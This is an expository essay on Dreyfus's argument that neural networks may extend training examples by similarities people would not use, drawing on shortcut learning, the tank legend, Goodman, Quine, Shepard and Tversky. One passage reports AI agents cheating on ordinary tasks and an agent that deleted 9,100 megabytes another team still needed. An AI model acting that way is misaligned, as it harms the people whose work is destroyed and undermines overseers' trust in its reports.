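# Dreyfus's objection that neural networks generalize by the wrong similarities

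## What it means for a trained network to generalize

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Its generalization is how it responds to inputs that were not among those examples, and nearly all its usefulness depends on this. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) and his brother Stuart argued that a network's construction and training determine which similarities it uses to extend its examples to new cases, and that nothing ensures that these are the similarities that matter to people. They first published the objection in 1988, when networks were small and few people used them.

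### Weights and training

A network consists of simple units in layers. An input layer receives the data, an output layer produces the response, and one or more hidden layers lie between them (Millière, 2024, *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*). Each connection between units has a weight, a number that gives its strength.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a network small enough to describe in full. Its job is to tell a picture of a star from a picture of a moon. Each picture is a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels, so with one number for the brightness of each pixel the input is a list of 40,000 numbers. Three layers of 1,024 units follow, then two output units, one for "star" and one for "moon". A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products together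 with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A unit in the first layer has 40,000 such weights, and the whole network has about 43 million. Once the weights are fixed, the network is a mathematical function, so the same picture always yields the same answer. The architecture, meaning the number of units and how they are connected, determines which functions are possible, and the weights determine which of them the network computes.

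Training is a search for good weights that starts from random ones, with which the network can only guess. The trainers show the network pictures with the correct labels and compute an error for each. Geirhos and colleagues used the standard measure, cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. An even guess (p = 0.5) gives an error of 0.69, and a confident correct answer (p = 0.99) gives an error of 0.01. The training program uses calculus to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For the star-and-moon network, the program adjusted the 43 million weights after every 100 pictures and went through the 4,000 training pictures five times, making 200 adjustments in all. The network then labelled every training picture correctly.

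The network's trainers supplied pictures, labels, an architecture and a procedure for changing weights, but no definition of a star. The resulting rule is whatever function the final weights compute.

### New cases of the same kind

A perfect score on the training pictures proves little, because a network with 43 million weights might get 4,000 pictures right by storing them one by one. Engineers therefore split their data at random before training. They adjust the weights using only one part, the training set, and measure the error on the other, the test set. A network that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of the training examples.

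Since chance alone decides which picture goes into which set, both sets come from the same source, or in technical language from the same probability distribution. The textbook definition of generalization has this assumption built in. In the version that *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) gives, a learning procedure generalizes if, whatever the source, it turns a random sample S into a rule h for which

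|err(h) − err(S, h)| ≤ α

with probability at least 1 − β. Here err(S, h) is the share of mistakes that the rule makes on the training sample, err(h) is the share it would make on fresh cases from the same source, and α and β are small numbers. The definition asks less than the word suggests. A rule that is wrong half the time in training and half the time afterwards satisfies it perfectly. And it covers no case at all from any other source.

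### New cases of another kind

Geirhos and colleagues deliberately placed every star in the training set in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the team tested it on 2,000 more pictures, half stars and half moons, with the shapes anywhere on the canvas, its accuracy fell to 51.0%.

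That number is about what one would expect from a network that had learned to classify the shapes only by their location. A star or a moon placed at random lands in one of the "star" quarters half the time, so such a network gets half its answers right by chance.

At least three rules fit the training pictures, because the moons and stars differed in shape, in location, and in the number of white pixels, the moons being smaller. The designers intended the network to learn the shape rule. But all three rules give the same answer on any picture with the training layout, so no test set from that source, however large, could have exposed the difference. It showed up only on pictures of another kind, where the rules disagree.

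Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the same 4,000 pictures. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the picture. This one then averaged the results over the whole canvas, so little information about location reached the final decision. It scored 100% in training and 100% on the scattered shapes. Since the data had not changed, it was the architecture that led the network to learn one rule that fit the data rather than another, an influence that learning theorists call inductive bias. The convolutional network may still not have learned shape, though. The test changed the shapes' positions but not their sizes, so a network that only measured the white area could also have scored 100%. Ruling that out would require varying the size too, and then any other feature that differed between the stars and moons in the training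 pictures.

Researchers use "generalization" for success on new cases from the same source as the training data and for success on cases from outside it, though a network can succeed at the first and fail completely at the second. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from tasks on sequences of symbols. If every training sequence has at most 16 symbols, a sequence of 100 lies outside the source of the training data, and the mathematical guarantees that hold for sequences of up to 16 no longer apply. Researchers usually call such a change between training and use distribution shift.

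Researchers often test generalization on conditions the training data already covers, which is easier than testing it on new ones. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) surveys research on predicting wear and failure in machines. Many papers in that field report that their models generalize, but most of the evidence came from conditions the training data already covered. Direct tests on new conditions, environments or machines were very rare. The survey also notes that methods that add simulated cases to the training data often do better on unfamiliar conditions than a rival trained on less data. Part of that gain comes from the extra data, which also makes the conditions less unfamiliar.

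So whether a case is of "the same kind" depends on what was in the training set. If Geirhos and colleagues had scattered the shapes in their training pictures, scattered shapes would have been ordinary test cases, and the location rule would have failed during training. This matters a great deal in the later debate, because today's networks train on so much data that it is often hard to say what would count as a new kind of case for them.

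### How networks get their examples

The star-and-moon network used supervised learning, in which the trainers supply the correct output for every training input. In reinforcement learning, they supply only a signal of how well an action turned out, and the system adjusts itself to increase its reward or reduce its penalty. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, illustrated this with a device that learns the shortest route across a city. The device finds out only how long each block was, not which turn was right at an intersection.

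Most large systems now begin with pretraining, which is broad training on a very large dataset before any training for a particular task. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Supervised or reinforcement learning then shapes what it does for users.

The reward signal and the broader data still leave open how a network should treat new cases. Dreyfus thought reinforcement learning was closer to the way people acquire skills, since it needs no all-knowing teacher. He added that when possible situations far outnumber those encountered in training, the device still needs some way to assign good actions and values to new ones.

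### Dreyfus and his two arguments

Dreyfus was born in Terre Haute, Indiana, studied at Harvard, taught at MIT in the early 1960s and moved in 1968 to Berkeley, where he stayed for the rest of his career. He worked on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from a careful description of experience, and above all on Martin Heidegger. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam*, he took from Heidegger the idea that practical engagement with the world is more basic than conceptual understanding. His brother Stuart, a Berkeley professor of industrial engineering and operations research, collaborated with him on much of the work about computers.

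Dreyfus first criticized the then-dominant kind of artificial intelligence, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules for the computer to apply. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that work in each had succeeded quickly at first and then stalled. He thought it stalled because such programs could not have three human abilities. People can keep things at the fringe of awareness without examining them one by one, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. The paper drew objections from AI researchers at MIT that helped to delay his tenure there, according to the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam* (2017). Dreyfus expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he reissued twenty years later as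 *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

This first argument, in its mature form, is about common sense. Dreyfus held that our everyday grasp of what is relevant is a skill, and that nobody can write a skill out as a list of facts and rules. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre, but a grandmaster sees which move to make, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think the grandmaster was still following those rules unconsciously.

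None of this applies to neural networks, whose builders write no rules for the task. Dreyfus welcomed them. They gave him an answer to critics who asked how intelligent behaviour could arise if not from rules, and he took their success as evidence that a system can cope with a domain without having a theory of it. The 1965 paper had already allowed that progress might come from an entirely different sort of computer, with the human brain as the only existing prototype.

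The objection to networks is therefore a separate argument and needs a separate verdict. Dreyfus and Dreyfus first made it in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) and repeated it in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). Everyone agrees, they wrote, that an intelligent network must generalize, giving further inputs of the same type the same output, but "What counts as the same type?" The designer has one answer in mind, but the examples fit many. The 1992 paper explains that which answer the trained network embodies depends on its starting weights, the learning procedure, the choice of training cases and how the designer encodes inputs and outputs. When the network then does something unexpected, one can call it a failure to generalize, but one can equally well say that the network was following a different definition of the type all along. For example, the star-and-moon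 network answers "moon" when shown a star in the top left corner, which is correct by the location rule. People mostly agree about which continuations of a series of examples are reasonable. The brothers suspected that a network would share that sense only if it also shared much of what produces it in us, perhaps the brain's architecture and initial wiring, along with human needs and a human body.

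The Dreyfus brothers expected this to cause trouble, and wrote in 1988 that network research might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". Today's deep networks have many hidden layers and train on far more data than the networks the brothers knew. By Millière's account, deep networks had already matched or passed people on many long-standing tests by 2024, and they generalize beyond their training data much better than those earlier networks. They have improved well beyond that level since. The objection was wrong as a forecast of how capable networks would become.

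But the objection was also a claim about which rule a network picks up, and greater capability alone does not settle that. Companies now give whole tasks to AI agents, systems built on such networks that act on their own over many steps. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. "Free up space" and "free up space without wrecking anyone's work" call for the same action most of the time, but they called for different actions here.

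Cheating rates are only indirect evidence for Dreyfus's claim because they do not distinguish an agent that learned the wrong rule from one that correctly represents what the user wanted but acts against it. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is also evidence against any strong version of the objection under which a network without a human brain or body could not learn such distinctions at all. The test cannot show how well that rate would hold in situations unlike its 25 scenarios.

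## Dreyfus's argument, premise by premise

Dreyfus made the objection in a few pages each of four works that are mainly about other things, and he never set it out as a list of steps. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus 1988) is mostly about the rivalry between rule-based AI and neural networks, and it discusses generalization only in the last three pages. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus 1992) is about how people become experts. Dreyfus repeated the argument that same year in his introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he made it part of an account of skilled action that he took from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

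An argument scattered like this is easy to miss. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), for example, treats the 1992 book as an attack on rule-based AI and then tries to supply a critique of deep learning, although the book's introduction already contains one.

Assembled from the four texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. To be intelligent among people, a network must extend its examples to new cases as people do.
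2. Any set of examples fits many types. An unexpected answer may therefore show that the network was using another type, and not that it failed to generalize.
3. So something besides the examples settles which type the network uses.
4. If the designer leaves this open, the result is arbitrary. If the designer restricts the hypothesis space, meaning the set of rules that the network is able to learn, then the network has only the designer's judgement, and only for one context.
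5. In people, the brain, the body and upbringing settle it.
6. Networks lack these.

The conclusion is that a network will not extend its examples as people do, or at least that nobody should expect it to.

### Why the similarities should be ours

Dreyfus's first premise is that a network has to generalize as people do. Everyone who builds networks accepts that a network has to generalize, but Dreyfus wrote in 2002 that one that generalizes differently from people cannot learn our skills and will "fail to find its way about in our world".

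Perhaps a machine need not group things as we do, since an unfamiliar grouping might teach us something. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles suggested in 2006 that devices with their own categories might enrich human perception, though they might also divide up the world in ways radically different from their trainers'. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints the passage.

Dreyfus had considered and rejected this hope in 1992. He imagined a system that always put an object and its mirror image in different classes, but counted objects as similar if they cast the same shadow or had any red on them. People normally see mirror images as alike, which Dreyfus attributed to our having bodies. He thought we would learn nothing from such a system and would call it unteachable, or stupid. He also quoted a Jorge Luis Borges story about a Chinese encyclopedia that divides animals into categories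 including those belonging to the Emperor, stray dogs, those "included in the present classification", and those that look like flies from a long way off.

Most of the classes in Borges's list of animals, such as stray dogs, are clear on their own. The list is absurd because nobody could have a reason to sort animals that way. This fits Dreyfus's view that which similarities matter depends on what people are trying to do.

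Still, his answer works only against a device that *cannot* learn our groupings, not against one that can use ours and also proposes others. The mirror images are also a more awkward example than he allowed, because people treat them as alike for some purposes and different for others. A shoe shop has to keep left shoes apart from right ones, and a child learning to read has to tell b from d. So there is no single human standard for a network to match. To work among people, a network needs to be able to pick up whichever similarity the task calls for. That is a reasonable demand on a system that follows everyday instructions, but it matters much less for a chess program, which we can judge by whether it wins.

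### Why the examples do not settle the type

The brothers illustrated the second premise with the puzzles on intelligence tests that ask for the next term of a series. They gave no particular series, but 1, 2, 4 will do. Most people answer 8, because each number is double the one before. But 7 also fits, because the steps may be growing: add 1, add 2, add 3. In fact every answer fits. The formula

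f(n) = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

gives 1, 2 and 4 for the first three terms whatever number c is, because the part after the plus sign is zero for all three. The fourth term is 8 + 6c. So c = 0 gives 8, c = −1/6 gives 7 and c = 15 gives 98. A longer series does not help, since one can add another bracket for each extra term.

The argument so far is mathematics. The brothers' further claim, that a surprising answer may just reveal a different type, is more doubtful, because a trained network gives some answer to every input. There is always a set of pictures that it labels "moon", and one can call that set a type. Dreyfus and Dreyfus came close to this point when they discussed hidden units. They noted that each unit responds to some set of input patterns, so one can invent a name for the set and describe the unit as a detector of the feature with that name.

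Attributing a different type to a network is so easy that it explains nothing unless someone can state the type and use it to predict further answers. The location rule passes that test, since it correctly predicts how the star-and-moon network does on scattered shapes. When nobody can find such a rule, "it failed to generalize" is the better description.

The third premise follows almost directly. If the examples leave several answers open and the network gives one of them, something else must have determined which one. In their 1992 paper, Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that networks have so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of training cases do not determine them all. They thought that networks trained on the same cases might therefore give completely different answers to new ones. In 2002 Dreyfus offered a more general reason, that everything is similar to everything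 else in indefinitely many ways, an idea the philosophers Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine had already examined.

### The tank story

Both 1992 texts illustrate these premises with a story. In the story, the army wanted a network to spot tanks hidden among trees, in the early days of neural networks. Researchers photographed a forest without tanks and then the same forest with tanks partly hidden behind the trees. They trained a network on some of the pictures, and it sorted the others correctly as well. To be sure, they took new pictures in the same forest, and this time the network could not tell which ones had tanks. Eventually someone noticed that the original tank pictures all came from a sunny day and the original empty ones from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

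The tank story is probably untrue. Dreyfus and Dreyfus called it a "legend" in their paper, but in the book Dreyfus dropped that word and told the story as fact. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects about twenty other tellings, which differ in nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet, or made of plywood, and the photos of them can be distinguished by the clouds, the time of day, or how the film was developed. In one version the researchers are embarrassed within hours, and in another unmanned tanks start firing wildly in hazy weather. None cites an original source. The brothers' version is the oldest one in print in the collection, though a BBC documentary series had broadcast something similar in November 1991. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman ruled out a set of tank images that the army collected in 1993 as the story's origin, because the story was already in print by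 then.

The story most likely began as a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that it came from him. About fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker explain how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might have learned only to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not claim that anyone ever checked.

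*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the speaker was presenting work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a method for recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. If so, Fredkin's guess was probably wrong, because their team was already processing the pictures to remove absolute brightness. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. That secrecy would explain why nobody corrected the rumour. The military setting at least is realistic. O'Connor (2022) used declassified CIA documents to trace early American intelligence research on automatically recognizing features in photographs, including work with the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's pioneering neural network.

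The argument doesn't depend on the story. The brothers made it without the story in 1988, and Dreyfus did so again in 2002. A real experiment by Geirhos and colleagues also produced the same kind of failure in the star-and-moon network. But they designed the experiment to produce that failure, so it cannot show how often such failures happen by accident.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank legend exaggerates the danger, because engineers now routinely train networks on copies of their pictures that they have randomly brightened, darkened, shifted or flipped, so brightness is not much use as a clue. Real losses of accuracy also tend to be partial. In a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, which used an older kind of classifier, accuracy at recognizing cars fell from 57% to 36% when the researchers moved the classifier to another collection of pictures. That is a large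 drop, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars.

Random brightening, however, works only because the engineers already know that brightness has nothing to do with whether a picture contains a tank. The fourth premise is about this kind of help from engineers.

### The designer's dilemma

Dreyfus wrote that network builders were at first pleased that their networks started as blank slates, because nobody had to put in any intelligence beforehand. Then they found that an unrestricted learner could not be relied on to generalize as people do. Dreyfus supported this claim with a statistical paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) and a psychological one by Shepard (1989). The builders therefore began to decide in advance which rules would be acceptable, and to look for architectures that could compute only those.

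The series 1, 2, 4 shows how this works. Suppose a designer builds a learner that allows only series in which each term is the same multiple of the one before. Two terms are then enough to determine the rest, and the term after 4 is 8. Another designer's learner allows only series that come from a quadratic formula, an² + bn + c. It needs three terms, and its next term is 7. Each learner will seem to its own designer to have found the right principle. But both were given the same examples, so their answers differ because the designers allowed different kinds of series.

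Dreyfus accepted this for what he called toy problems, where everyone knows what a reasonable generalization is. Outside them, he thought, much of human intelligence lies in generalizing in a way that suits the context, and a network limited to a fixed set of rules has no common sense to carry from one context to another. For example, the convolutional network that did well on scattered stars and moons would be a poor choice for telling whether a ball is in the left or right half of a picture. If the designer doesn't limit the rules, the network's generalization is again arbitrary.

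Dreyfus considered whether a network could find out for itself which features matter, and discussed a procedure that the AI researchers David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling had published in 1991. The procedure begins by treating all situations alike, keeps statistics on every feature, and marks a feature as relevant once it seems to make a difference. Dreyfus objected that a feature may matter only in combination with others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty features have more than a billion (2³⁰) subsets. A feature may also matter only in some situations, and the one that matters may not be among those the procedure tracks.

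Dreyfus told a story about a baseball manager to show how relevance works in practice. Late in a game, the manager replaces a batter with a substitute, who hits a home run. The team's owner is upset anyway, because the computer shows that the substitute has the lower batting average. The manager points out that the substitute has the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner agrees, but replies that the substitute does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. They disagree about which facts are relevant, so more facts will not settle the argument.

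Combinatorial explosion is a good objection to a program that keeps a separate tally for each combination, but it doesn't apply to today's deep networks, whose hidden layers form combinations of features during training without listing the alternatives. Dreyfus thought the brain probably does something vaguely like Chapman and Kaelbling's procedure, so he can't have believed that learning relevance from experience was impossible.

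The dilemma's weakest point is the phrase "for one context". In 2002 Dreyfus accepted that the structure of the brain restricts which generalizations people can make, but people still adapt to new contexts. A broad enough restriction therefore does not prevent adaptation, and he gave no reason why a designer could never find one.

In their 1992 paper, the Dreyfus brothers also described a third option, in which a network might learn rules first and examples afterwards, which would make its generalizations less arbitrary. They compared this to human experts, who mostly agree although each has learned from different cases. They explained this agreement by the experts' similar early training in the same explicit rules and concepts, which could leave their brains alike enough that their different later experiences rarely lead them to totally different responses.

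They thought the practical problems were immense. A chess concept such as "weakness on the king side" probably has no strict definition and develops from many particular positions, so the designer would have to reproduce that development before the main training could start. Even so, once there is a third option, the dilemma shows only that the problem is hard, not that it has no solution.

### From human agreement to human bodies

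If examples never settle the type, people have the same problem as networks. Dreyfus himself asked in 2002 how human beings ever come to generalize alike. He answered that they share a brain structure, similar satisfactions, and a kind of body that affects what they encounter early and often. The brothers had earlier also mentioned upbringing, in 1988 as goals a person picks up from a culture and in 1992 as "socialization". A disembodied network has none of this. It has no up and down, no front and back, no direction in which it moves more easily, and no feelings about its successes and failures.

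Even if all of that is true, it doesn't follow that a network cannot share our similarities. If brain, body and upbringing make people agree, they are *enough* to produce agreement. The argument works only if they are also *necessary*, so that nothing else could lead a network to the same agreement. A pocket calculator gets the same sums as people do without having a body. Dreyfus could fairly reply that arithmetic has explicit rules and everyday similarity does not, but he would then need to explain why rules are the only other way to reach agreement, and the four texts contain no such explanation.

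Dreyfus and Dreyfus come closest in the 1992 paper, where they conclude, straight after the tank story, that a network "must share size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization with the human brain". The story does not support so strong a conclusion, because even if it happened, the researchers could have dealt with the problem by photographing the forest with and without tanks on the same days.

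### How strong the conclusion is

Dreyfus's wording varies in strength. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote "perhaps" about the brain's architecture but, in the next sentence, "must" about human needs and a humanlike body, at least for a network that is to form its associations from its own experience and not from a trainer's instructions. The 1992 paper uses "must" for the brain as well. In his book of the same year, Dreyfus went back to "perhaps" about the brain but insisted that a network must share our commonsense understanding of the world. In 2002 he wrote that the odds were "overwhelming" against a disembodied network seeing the similarities that we see.

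Dreyfus makes two different claims. The first is that, even in principle, no system without something like a human brain and body could extend examples as people do. A single counterexample would refute this. The second is practical. Nobody knew how to build a network that generalizes as people do, and the prospects were poor. Later progress could overturn that forecast.

Most of what Dreyfus wrote supports the practical reading. In the 1992 introduction, he remarked that nobody had proved even rule-based AI impossible. He thought it reasonable to hold that engineers could in principle understand the brain's mechanisms and copy them in hardware, at least for restricted domains. But he considered it very unlikely that anyone would build a device enough like us "to act and learn in our world". In their paper of the same year, Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why networks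 should not succeed at chess, where bodily needs and social habits hardly matter. Sharkey, who compares Dreyfus with the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, even faults him for "excessive receptivity" to neural-network AI, a criticism that would make little sense if Dreyfus had thought networks hopeless in principle.

Dreyfus's reasons for the forecast reflected the time in which he wrote. He pointed out that no one knew how the brain finds what is relevant, and that the brain could accumulate statistics on a scale "far beyond current or foreseeable computers". How the brain finds what is relevant is still largely unknown, but computers have become far more powerful, and engineers have built capable networks without an explanation of the brain.

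Dreyfus already had some neural network successes to explain in 1992. A network called NETtalk had learned to read English text aloud. Its pronunciation got noticeably worse on new text, but native speakers could still understand it. Dreyfus relayed the critics' explanation that the listeners were making sense of garbled sounds. A backgammon program had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and, to its designer's surprise, reached the level of a good human tournament player. Dreyfus suggested that backgammon might not require accurate generalization.

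He may have been right about both. But if we take every success to show only that the task did not need accurate generalization, no success could count against the argument. Its defenders have to say in advance which tasks do need accurate generalization. Dreyfus gave at least a rough answer. He conceded that networks might master chess, but in 2002 he still expected a disembodied network to fail at coping in the human world, where it would have to pick out what is relevant to us and recognize what we find obvious.

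## Whether anything is similar to anything else

Dreyfus's most general reason for thinking that examples leave the type open is that everything is similar to everything else in indefinitely many ways. Taken literally, this is easy to confirm. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on without end. Neither can hear well, and a person can drop either one. They also differ in just as many ways.

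Nobody would call plums and lawnmowers alike on these grounds. Whether the claim helps Dreyfus depends on why such similarities don't count and whether a network could disregard them too.

### Goodman's seven strictures

Nelson Goodman made the fullest case for the claim in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, where he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He examined seven purposes for which philosophers had used similarity and argued that it serves none of them.

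Four of the jobs given to similarity concern signs and performances. Similarity does not make one thing a picture of another, since a dime resembles other dimes without being a picture of them. It does not make two marks the same letter, since a printed "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A". Two performances of a symphony can sound very different and still be performances of the same work if the players follow the same score. Saying that we call a sound soft because it is like soft materials explains nothing, since any sound is like soft materials in some way.

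Goodman's other arguments bear directly on learning from examples. He imagined measurements that lie on a straight line. As with the series 1, 2, 4, the next measurement, whatever it is, will fit some curve that also passes through the earlier points. So the future is certain to be like the past in some way, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict it.

He also asked whether a learner could discover qualities from likenesses between pairs of things. Of three discs, one might be half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and the third half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. The remaining stricture, which rests on a short mathematical argument, is that nobody can measure similarity by counting shared properties.

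### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe published the ugly duckling theorem in 1969. It is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story because it implies that a duckling and a swan are exactly as similar as two swans are.

The proof treats a property as the class of things that have it. Among n things there are 2ⁿ possible classes, since each thing is either in a class or out of it. For two swans, s and t, and a duckling, d, there are eight:

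{ }, {s}, {t}, {d}, {s, t}, {s, d}, {t, d}, {s, t, d}

Every pair of birds shares two classes. The swans s and t are both in {s, t} and {s, t, d}, s and the duckling d are both in {s, d} and {s, t, d}, and t and d are both in {t, d} and {s, t, d}.

The same happens with any number of things. Given n things, a class that contains a particular pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2. Each of these choices doubles the number of possible classes, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Among ten things, that is 256 of the 1,024 classes. Counting differences does not help either, because the number of classes that contain one member of a pair but not the other is also the same for every pair. Goodman's essay has the same count, except that he left out the empty class.

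The theorem depends on counting every class equally. The class {s, d} counts as much as {s, t}, even if its members have been grouped only by listing them together. Goodman considered counting only important properties, or counting them more heavily, but thought this was no help to philosophers because importance changes with context and interest. He described three glasses, two with colourless liquid and one with red. The colourless pair seem more alike at first. But if one contains water, the other hydrochloric acid, and the red one water with a drop of vegetable dye, the two glasses of water are more alike to a thirsty person who knows this.

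The glasses show that similarity depends on which properties, or respects, one compares and how much each counts, though a thirsty person makes that choice easily.

### Green and grue

Goodman had already shown in the 1950s how hard it is to say which properties should count. A thing is *grue* if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From the same evidence, a learner that extends "green" to new cases expects an emerald first examined in 2031 to be green, while a learner that extends "grue" expects it to be blue.

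Whether "grue" looks artificial depends on the words one starts with. Someone who starts with "green" and "blue" needs a date to define it. Goodman also defined a partner, *bleen*, which applies to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen if not.

Goodman's solution was that people have used "green" in many past predictions and have never used "grue". He thought that this entrenchment makes green the property to extend. His later essay suggests that our standards of similarity may come from our habits of prediction, rather than the reverse. This fits Dreyfus's objection, because a network with random weights starts without any history of using a language. But entrenchment is only a record of which predictions people make, and it does not explain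 why those predictions have turned out so well.

The location rule in the star-and-moon experiment was a realistic version of the grue problem, since it agreed with the shape rule on every training picture but disagreed with it on other pictures. Engineers don't need to worry about a network learning grue itself.

### Quine's innate spacing

W. V. Quine answered in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) that animals innately give some properties more weight than others. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his explanation that without a "prior spacing of qualities" all stimuli would be equally alike and we could never acquire a habit. Some standard of similarity must therefore exist before learning starts. Quine didn't think this was a problem for empiricists, since psychologists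 took it for granted.

He also wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that the standard of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits regularities in nature and so leads to reasonably successful expectations. For example, an animal that saw no similarity between one tiger and another would have been unlikely to survive for long.

Natural selection explains why our sense of similarity has served us well, but it can only favor what has already worked. Before 2030, animals that sorted things by grue would do exactly as well as animals that sorted them by green. Selection also depends on what helped our ancestors survive and breed, which is a small part of what there is to know.

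Explanations that appeal to perceived similarity may also be circular. *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020) asks how a strict behaviourist, who allows only observable behaviour as evidence, can use perceived similarity to explain a child's responses. If the only evidence that a child finds two things alike is that the child responds to them alike, then perceived similarity merely redescribes the response it is meant to explain. Inferring the spacing from some responses and using it to predict others avoids this circularity.

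In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, put Quine's problem among those that AI must evade rather than solve if it is to succeed. He was right that one can build a learner without a theory of similarity, as evolution did. But such a learner still treats some things as more similar than others, and its builder may not know which.

### How psychologists measure similarity

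Psychologists can use people's responses to many pairs of stimuli to place the stimuli on a map, with the ones people treat as more alike closer together. Roger Shepard found that these distances can predict how strongly a response generalizes from a familiar stimulus to a new one. Shepard and Kannappan report in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* that generalization falls off almost exactly exponentially with distance. If the tendency to respond drops to half at one step away, it drops to a quarter at two steps and an eighth at three.

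Shepard derived this curve from an assumption about what a learner is trying to find out. Suppose a bird discovers that a berry is good to eat, and that berries within some range of sizes are all good. The bird knows that this berry is inside the range but not where the range begins or ends. If the range has width s, a berry that differs in size by d is also inside it with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. The bird does not know s either, so it has to average over the possible widths. For one plausible spread of widths, in which a width s has probability density λ²se^(−λs), the average is

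∫ (1 − d/s) λ²se^(−λs) ds = e^(−λd), with s running from d to infinity.

Other reasonable spreads give nearly the same curve. So a learner can have good reason to generalize in a definite way even from a single example, provided it already has the map.

*Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* found that honeybees also follow Shepard's curve when they generalize about distance and direction from a landmark. A bee's brain and body are very unlike ours, so this way of generalizing does not require a human brain. But this isn't evidence that bees find the same things similar as we do, because the law describes only the shape of the curve, not which things are close together on the map. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* notes that the original law covered only generalization from one known stimulus to one new one, and only stimuli that fit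 on a continuous map.

A single map with fixed distances cannot capture everything about human similarity. The distance from a to b is the same as the distance from b to a, yet Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people typically judge North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. He proposed a formula that compares lists of features instead:

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A \ B) − βf(B \ A)

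Here A and B are the sets of features of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features stands out. The first term covers the features they share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The numbers θ, α and β are the weights of the three terms. If α is larger than β, the distinctive features of the thing named first count more, and people who know more about China than about North Korea will give the asymmetrical answers that Tversky found.

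Changing the weight of one feature can change which object a zebra more closely resembles. Suppose a zebra has three features (stripes, four legs and a mane), a horse has only the legs and mane, and a barber's pole has only the stripes. Suppose also that legs and mane count 1 each and stripes count w, with θ = 1 and α = β = ½. The zebra's similarity to the horse is then 2 − w/2, and its similarity to the pole is w − 1. At w = 1 the zebra is more similar to the horse, by 1.5 to 0, but at w = 3 it is more similar to the pole, by 2 to 0.5.

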